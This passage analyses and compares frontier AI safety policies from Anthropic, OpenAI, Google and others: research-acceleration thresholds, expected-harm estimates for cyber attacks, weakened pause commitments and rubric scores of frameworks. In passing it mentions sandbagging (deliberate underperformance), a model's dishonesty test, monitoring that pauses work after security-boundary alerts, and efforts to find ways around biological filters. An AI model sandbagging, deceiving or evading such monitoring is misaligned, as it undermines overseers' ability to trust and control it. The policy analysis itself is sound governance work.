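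OpenAI's related definition, its Critical level for self-improvement, includes a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Anterola and colleagues show that the two companies' definitions can be equivalent. At twice the normal rate, a year brings one extra year of progress. At five times the normal rate, three months bring (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year. The definitions match only if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal rate.

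The paper proposes the fivefold version as a common minimum and tries it on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of about 16. That is 2.7 times the earlier pace, so the model did not cross the proposed minimum. But the pace had more than doubled. If it had lasted a year, with automation as the main cause, Anthropic might have had to declare its own threshold crossed while the common one remained uncrossed, because a minimum that every company can accept will miss some of what stricter thresholds would catch.

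### Expected harm as a common unit

For cyber attacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues try to express the companies' different thresholds in a single unit. They want a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving each company free to be stricter. For each type of attack they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm a model adds is the total across all types of attack with AI, minus the total without it. The result is then multiplied by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The number is 1 for a service open to the public and 2 for weights that anyone can download, since users can copy the weights and remove the safeguards.

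One of their ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They start from 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

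The 60% comes from the simulated network attack mentioned above, which has 32 steps and which Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten runs. Applying their multipliers for this type of attacker gives these results:

| How the company releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | 2 | $24 billion |
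| Public service | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $0.1 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 |

All ten types of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year for a public service. To get that below $1 billion, the figure borrowed from California's law, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

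Anterola and colleagues repeatedly describe these inputs as illustrative, and small changes in them greatly change the result. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. When they estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of passing each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, which would reduce the added harm from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. But they apply the 60% only to the additional attempts. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. They chose the starting figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, an estimate of the world's yearly cybercrime damage that could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion.

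Their only strong claim is that public release of such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm at every point in that range. Almost any assumed increase in cybercrime would exceed $1 billion, which is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. California's figure also concerns a single incident, whereas most of their yearly total comes from many small frauds. They acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. They also count no benefit from defenders' use of AI, but by their own estimate, $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the additional harm from the less sophisticated attacks.

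A more basic problem with using the calculation as a threshold is that it gives about $50 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. Nearly all of that comes from phishing, malware and fraud, so the dollar figure barely distinguishes the models that worry security researchers from those that don't.

Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum on the test itself. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the whole attack even once within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Under this rule, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards in April 2026, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold in its framework.

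This threshold is much better than the dollar figure because an outsider can check it, but its statistical safeguard does nothing. To avoid acting on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. With that method, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, just as a test of safeguards depends on the number of tries. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would probably not cross the line in ten runs but almost certainly would in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of runs in advance but don't propose one.

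### Why biology has no common minimum

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are already worded similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic refer to help for people with basic technical training, and Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues still could not set a minimum, because they had no values to put into the formula.

Police records, insurers and surveys provide at least rough figures for cybercrime. There have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance that an imaginary attacker would pass each stage, from planning to release, but they can't check these estimates against real attacks.

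A good test might make up for some of this. For cyber attacks, the simulated network covers the attack from start to finish, and models still have room to improve on it. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, has been validated by researchers outside one company, and hasn't already been mastered by models. Models do extremely well on questions about planning, but few tests address the later stages, where physical work and practical skill are the main obstacles.

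The formula also makes it hard to say how much help with planning matters. The chance of completing the whole process is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

If a model doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage, it doubles P, however difficult the laboratory work remains. But P might rise only from one in a million to two in a million, which would cross a threshold of "twofold uplift" even though the danger had hardly changed. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this by requiring the uplift to be concentrated in the stages that currently hold attackers back. They describe such a threshold, with Anthropic's twofold level as a possible trigger, but the stage-by-stage estimates it needs do not yet exist. They also warn that automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are already weakening the physical obstacles, so any reassurance from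 those obstacles may not last.

Leaving the number of expected deaths blank was more informative than calculating one from invented figures, because governments and companies can see from the gap which research to pay for.

### What numbers add

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even though the evidence is uncertain, so that people know when they are approaching one. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, and work through phishing as an example. Such a network shows how uncertainty in one estimate affects the others, but it cannot make up for estimates that lack good grounds.

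The strongest argument for numbers is that they make a disagreement specific. The claim that "trusted access greatly reduces risk" is hard to dispute, but a reader can question a multiplier of 0.009 by asking how often the company's identity checks let in the wrong people, how often customers lose control of their accounts, and how often users get round the filters. A company could measure all of these and give the results to an auditor. If the exposure multiplier turned out to be 0.05, the $12 billion in the ransomware example would fall to $600 million instead of $108 million, and everyone could see which assumption had changed.

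Anterola and colleagues say that the 1.5% target could reasonably be anything from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent, and that it depends on unsourced multipliers. A compliance team could easily copy "1.5%" into a checklist without these caveats, much as the magazine writers whom Fahnestock studied dropped the biologists' "appear to". The result would look more rigorous than OpenAI's unquantified High level but rest on weaker evidence.

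Anthropic's 81-fold example carries less of this risk because it illustrates what a word means and is not an estimate of anything in the world. The count of completed attacks is also safe enough to include in a policy, if the policy also states the number of runs and the computing budget. Estimates of worldwide harm should go in the supporting analysis, where readers can see the range and substitute their own assumptions.

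## How wording changed between versions of the same policy

A company's threshold may differ from a researcher's because different people wrote them for different readers. But two versions of one policy have the same publisher and much the same purpose, so if a phrase disappears between them, someone probably chose to remove it. Readers can't tell why from the texts alone. Companies often give a reason, but their explanation is also a public statement, and readers have to check whether it accounts for the change.

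Anthropic narrowed a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy by changing a footnote. The standard is part of the policy's stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, and protects a model's weights from theft. Until May 2025 it explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's control. On May 14 Anthropic extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its revision log that someone seeking a biological weapon is more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so the change is also consistent with a company weakening a standard it was about to have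 to meet.

### Requirements that Anthropic had missed

When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it also admitted falling short of version 1.0 in four ways. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy, although on one reading it should have updated the policy first. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The tests in one domain did not explicitly establish the sixfold safety margin that version 1.0 required between a tested model and a dangerous one.

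Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests, dropped the sixfold margin, and resolved the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks. Only the missing techniques led mainly to a change in practice, as Anthropic began to track such gaps systematically. The company closed part of the gap between policy and practice by changing the policy, whereas Meyer and Rowan would expect such a gap to persist.

Anthropic's reasons for relaxing the rules are plausible. Teams that had to test every three months had less time to improve their methods, and nobody could say with confidence how large the margin should be. Still, a company can always become compliant by relaxing the rules it has broken, so outsiders need to see its admissions that it broke the old rules as well as the new text, and Anthropic published both.

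### The commitment to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, tied capability levels to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept that commitment.

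The promise had exceptions from the start. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Under a footnote in version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment made "without regard to" what other developers did, which is stronger than the old text.

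Since version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
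| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specified |

Anthropic considers something like the last situation likely enough to prepare for, so the promise to delay doesn't apply when competitive pressure would be strongest. Both promises also require evidence about competitors, so neither applies if Anthropic can't tell how careful they are.

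Readers noticed the gap, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The policy now states that the company "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases. The clarification corrects a possible misreading but adds no duty, since any company is free to pause.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could keep up. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported a delay in training. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy.

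The weaker text therefore did not stop Anthropic from pausing, but the company can end a voluntary pause on its own judgment without breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing down but called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why Anthropic separated plans from recommendations

Version 3.0 also divided the safeguards for each threshold into two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and one for what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help a well-funded team develop novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong as ASL-3 and cover more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following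 the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements at the highest levels. On the last point, it cited RAND's finding that the top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible.

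Anthropic used biology to explain what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that a model's risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

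The ambiguity of the thresholds explains why Anthropic wanted to change how it assesses capability, but not why it gave up the general commitment to pause. When Anthropic was unsure about biological risk, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. By its own account, the ambiguity was harmful because it weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. The change to the pause commitment rests on the argument about competition, which would apply even if every threshold were clear.

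The rewrite also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Version 2.0 required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", so a model needed stronger safeguards if Anthropic could not make that case. In version 3.4, the threshold for automated research counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so uncertainty about that threshold now favours carrying on rather than precaution. Anthropic does promise to make a serious effort to investigate the case for risk and to publish an account of what it finds.

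### Clearer wording, unclear measurement

This threshold has had more attention than any other part of the policy. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and has revised it three times in 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold refers to the rate of progress itself.

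Version 3.4 made the definition more exact and harder to meet by settling a difficult case. Suppose AI capabilities improve by ten points in each of two years, but would have improved by only five in the second year without AI tools. The tools have doubled that year's progress, but the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

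Even so, specialists could not agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". A figure of 1.97 could hardly have satisfied a rule that required Anthropic to show it was "sufficiently far" from the threshold.

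On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy's wording allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". But the day before, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, and both promises to delay depend on that.

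As Zinner recounts, Anthropic warned in the October 26 version of its investor filing that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. In the November 2 version, it added that this had already happened. Securities law penalises companies that present a known problem as merely possible, which may be why this text became franker.

### Whether Anthropic broke a commitment

Critics of version 3.0 say Anthropic abandoned a promise just as it began to matter. The texts support them on the main point. The policy once required a pause whenever safeguards fell behind, and now requires one only under certain conditions. The reason for the change was competition, which was foreseeable in 2023 and is when a promise to hold back matters most.

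Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company kept its existing safeguards and added reporting duties. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In its new Risk Reports, it must state whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, which makes it harder to mislead the public with a redacted version. If a report on a highly capable model omits important information, outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the unredacted text and publish their view.

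The new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. Some are more exact than the old commitments. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that is at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after a comparison with the outsiders' findings over almost five months, though it judged for itself which findings were more substantial.

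The charge and the defence are compatible, because the critics are talking about future models and the defence is mostly about present ones. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it had originally promised to pause until it met requirements it had not yet written. It could have kept that promise and made the requirements easy. The wording about pausing would have stayed the same, so a comparison of versions would not have shown the loss. Anthropic says it considered this option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

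Legal risk may also explain the rewrite, which appeared about eight weeks after California's law made firm promises riskier. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic doesn't mention legal risk as a reason and addresses the California law through a separate compliance framework.

### The cyber category

Version 2.0 named cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold for it. Version 3.4 has no cyber category. The log entries after version 3.0 don't mention its removal, so Anthropic presumably dropped the category in the February rewrite. Neither the log nor the announcement of version 3.0 explains why.

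The timing looks poor because within about two months Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete a simulated attack on a company network. A reader who followed only the scaling policy might conclude that Anthropic had stopped treating cyber attacks as a severe risk.

But Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers of cyber risk, and the company says it wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its highest priorities. The cyber category may therefore have gained detail and legal force by moving there. Readers can't find out from the log where the category went, though one sentence would have been enough.

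### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each area from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It could release the model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every such rating was high or lower.

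OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a narrower tracking list, limited to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to a list of research subjects, along with long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. Six months earlier, Anthropic had similarly decided that reaching its own threshold for self-replication would prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

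OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now handles the risk through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may work, but none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back. The requirement that a risk be measurable keeps empty categories out of the framework, but it also means that a large danger nobody can yet measure gets less protection than a smaller one with a good test.

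The 2025 version kept only two levels, High and Critical. It replaced the limits on ratings after safeguards, such as "Medium or lower", with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and company leaders decide. The old limits sound more exact, though someone still had to judge how far the safeguards had reduced a rating. OpenAI also promised Safeguards Reports, which describe the protections and how it has checked them, and added sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance, to its research topics.

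The new clause on competitors made the policy both more exact and more permissive, because it lists the conditions under which the company may adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. Anthropic's 2024 footnote served the same purpose with fewer conditions.

In its August 2026 post, OpenAI promised a revision that would cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

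For now, some of OpenAI's most exact rules are in the August post. When automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a stated capability. It is more specific than most of the framework because it identifies a system, a condition, a time limit and the people who must act. But OpenAI describes it as the "current implementation" and can replace it without revising a policy.

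### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 and replaced them in February 2025. Both versions are much shorter than a safety framework and cover all of the company's AI, so one wouldn't expect them to include thresholds.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | In constrained environments, in appropriate cases | Rigorous testing, without that qualification |
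| After release | Monitoring, in appropriate cases | Monitoring, without that qualification |
| Safety research | Develop AI in line with best practices from the field | Invest in research and benchmarks, and share what Google learns |
| Benefits and risks | If there is a material risk of harm, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Build AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
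| Uses ruled out | Technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, some surveillance, and uses that violate international law and human rights | No list |

The 2025 principles are arguably stronger on testing and monitoring, because the earlier phrase "in appropriate cases" let Google decide when to do either. Google also now promises to contribute to research, having previously promised to follow others. But an employee could have used the earlier list of excluded uses to object to a weapons contract, and nothing in the 2025 principles is as easy to apply. They do refer to international law and human rights, as standards that Google's oversight should respect.

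In its announcement, Google described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That is a motive for dropping the ban on weapons, but hardly for removing the whole list. By then Google DeepMind also had a Frontier Safety Framework with capability thresholds, so the most detailed safety commitments had moved to another document, much as Anthropic's cyber category did.

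### Gains and losses

The table below sorts the main changes from all three companies. "Lost detail" covers changes that removed a measure, a test condition or a list of controls without narrowing the subject.

| Kind of change | Changes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Anthropic: basic security no longer covers large-scale attacks or copying a model through its outputs (2.0); ASL-3 security exempts more insiders (2.2); no cyber category (3.0); full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance (3.4). OpenAI: no persuasion; nuclear threats and self-replication become research subjects. Google: no list of excluded uses | 7 |
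| Weaker verb | Anthropic: commitments on future safeguards become recommendations (3.0) | 1 |
| Lost or weaker trigger | Anthropic: self-replication prompts only more tests (2.0); tests every six months instead of three (2.0); no duty to define the next level's tests in advance (2.1); pause required only in two situations (3.0). OpenAI: exception for rivals' releases | 5 |
| Lost detail | Anthropic: no preset tests (2.0); no fixed testing budget or sixfold margin (2.0); no list of ASL-3 controls (2.0); no lists for future levels (3.0). OpenAI: no limit on ratings after safeguards | 5 |
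| Added detail or duty | Anthropic: threshold for AI research (2.0); reports on capabilities and safeguards (2.0); threshold for help to state weapons programmes (2.1); research threshold split in two (2.1); Risk Reports (3.0); Roadmap (3.0); outside review (3.0); progress distinguished from productivity (3.1); its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review (3.2); steady or slowing progress excluded (3.4); redactions disclosed (3.4). OpenAI: criteria for tracking a risk; Safeguards Reports; sandbagging as a research subject. Google: testing no longer limited to "appropriate cases" | 15 |

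The totals are 18 losses and 15 gains, though another reader might classify several of them differently. Only one change is mainly a switch to a weaker verb. The companies more often changed what a promise covers or when it applies, so a search for "will" turning into "may" would miss nearly all of the changes.

Seven of the 15 gains concern reports, public goals or reviews, and most of the others define a risk or threshold more exactly. Anthropic's losses came mainly in version 2.0, which removed much of the detail about how to test a model, and version 3.0, which removed much of what had to follow from a bad result. Readers of the policy can now learn more about how Anthropic judges a risk, but less about what it must do if the risk is too high.

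Each change counts equally in the totals, regardless of how much it matters. Disclosing redactions is one gain and narrowing the commitment to pause is one loss, but only the commitment to pause could have forced Anthropic to stop training a model.

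## Surveys of many company documents: discourse analysis, counts and scores

Comparing versions of one policy shows how a company's promises changed, but not whether other companies make similar ones. To find that out, researchers have to read many documents and reduce them to themes, counts or scores. Someone must first decide what each passage means, and readers of the results rarely see those decisions.

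### A critical reading of 75 documents

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) used critical discourse analysis, which treats language as a way of exercising power and is used to examine whose position a text strengthens. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results for each company, excluded irrelevant pages and work by outsiders, and finished in July 2025 with 75 documents, made up of 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion or interpretive pieces, and nine help or research pages.

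These documents are mostly written for the public and are very different from the controls that engineers follow. Google's search engine also determined which pages ranked first, including those on Google's own site.

The first author read a random sample of the documents and drafted labels, or codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". The first two authors revised these together, separately coded five more documents from each company, then revised the codes again and repeated the exercise. The first author then coded the whole collection. Further codes, such as "Cautious Innovation", recorded how the companies wrote as well as what they wrote about. Finally, the authors compared the codes across documents, looked for omissions and alternative meanings, and grouped the results into themes.

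One theme is that the companies spread responsibility widely. Google, for example, wants guidance from governments and civil society and warns users against trusting AI too much, but puts companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". De and colleagues distinguish this kind of responsibility from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. They found the documents unclear about who would face consequences for such harm.

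Another theme is safety as a continuous experiment. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it releases systems gradually and improves them as people use them. De and colleagues accept that this is a way of handling uncertainty, but argue that emphasizing AI's unpredictability also gives companies leeway to fail.

The authors' critical stance shapes these readings considerably. They define safety to include equitable access, transparency and accountability, so a company that concentrates on preventing harm falls short by that definition. They also searched for the word "responsibility", so the documents' emphasis on it is less surprising.

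Google wrote that companies alone should not set the standards for some contentious uses of AI, because "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". De and colleagues conclude that by treating these uses as exceptions, Google strengthened its authority over everything else. A more sympathetic reader would call this a concession. De and colleagues also treat Anthropic's call for "surgical" regulation as resistance to constraints, although the same document urged governments to act promptly. It is hard to think of anything a company could have written that would have counted against their interpretation.

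The finding about accountability is better supported, because anyone can search the documents for a named person and a consequence. But nearly all the paper's quotations from Google come from two documents, so the quoted evidence is narrower than readers might expect from the figure of 75. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings depend on their own position and do not generalise.

### Counting what the policies contain

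Counting leaves less room for interpretation, but it can hide differences in what documents mean by the same word. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered and who should carry it out. Many called for "responsible AI" without defining responsibility, and different guidelines assigned it to developers, designers or whole institutions.

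The frontier safety frameworks are more detailed than those guidelines, but counting their elements raises the same problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and six have all three.

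METR also prints the passages it relied on, and some give very little detail. It counts NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development because NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying what would make a pause necessary. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, counts the same in the total, although it specifies that it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the required level of security.

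Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets credit for conditions on deployment. It writes that AI systems may sometimes serve "special purposes" and need safeguards, and that companies should not deploy them in those cases. METR found no capability threshold in either Naver's or NVIDIA's framework, so both include a condition for stopping but don't specify the level of capability that triggers it.

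A precise condition can be nearly useless too. xAI promises to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK is below 50%. This condition includes a measure and a level, two of the parts missing from NVIDIA's sentence, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on the test would pass.

The count also depends on how each element is defined. METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but defined it as "intentions to implement" internal and external oversight. Anterola and colleagues changed intentions to mechanisms when they cited the result, writing that METR had found "accountability mechanisms in all 12".

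The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes other differences between frameworks that a yes-or-no count cannot show. For example, some provide for deleting a model's weights, while others go only as far as pausing development.

METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, all with capability thresholds. By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks had them. Meyer and Rowan's theory would lead us to expect a lower share among later adopters, who may want the legitimacy of a framework more than its restrictions. But the decline is weak evidence for the theory, because some of the later companies do not build frontier models and have less use for a threshold.

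The count is also out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. A new count would probably still include Anthropic as having conditions for halting development, since the company promises to delay in two situations. The total would then stay at eight, even though Anthropic's general commitment has become a conditional one.

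### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric can reflect such differences by giving partial credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025, revised 2026) scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Its authors work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so.

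The criteria belong to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. The overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%.

The table puts these scores next to METR's findings.

| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Halting deployment (METR) | Halting development (METR) | Overall score (SaferAI) |
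|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
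| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The two methods put the companies in much the same order. The six companies with all three elements have the six highest scores, and the one with none has the lowest. But METR's count is the same for Anthropic and Microsoft, although Microsoft's score is about half of Anthropic's. METR also found accountability in every framework, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave the typical framework only 20% for governance and gave seven of the twelve zero for internal audit.

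Anthropic's first place depends on how the dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on safeguards and governance. If governance counted half as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. The large gaps are more dependable, since no plausible set of weights would put Cohere near the top. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The paper discloses this and gives reasons for every score.

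A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues infer that most companies could do much better without inventing anything. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in capability, and the researchers suggest that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through.

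### How OpenAI got 16% for risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. OpenAI's score of 16% for setting one combines several judgements about what its Preparedness Framework says.

SaferAI gave OpenAI at least 50% for describing its risk tolerance in words, since OpenAI's framework defines severe harm in casualties and dollars. It gave OpenAI 10% for combining severity with probability, because the framework does not state what chance of such harm OpenAI would accept. The remaining criteria concern how a company chose its tolerance, including whether it sought outside guidance and justified any departure from industry norms, and nearly every company scored 0% on these. With SaferAI's weights applied, OpenAI's combined score is 16%.

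To score much higher, OpenAI would need a statement like the example in SaferAI's glossary, a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. OpenAI's definition gives no probability, so the company could release a model with a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing severe harm without plainly contradicting it. The low score is therefore fair as a description of the text.

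This is too harsh a judgement of the company. Anterola and colleagues could not find the data for such a calculation on biological weapons, so an exact probability from OpenAI might have been little more than a guess. SaferAI's results suggest the same difficulty. A company that copied the best practice of its peers would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet.

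The 16% figure also looks more exact than it is. Meta scored 75% for describing the harm it wants to prevent and 10% on probability, the same as OpenAI, and its overall score was 22%. Most of the difference between the two companies may come from one scorer's choice between giving a description 50% or 75%.

### Changes in the scores

A fixed rubric lets researchers score a company's text again after it is revised. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised theirs during SaferAI's study, and both lost points. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated research as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. The new version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who must act.

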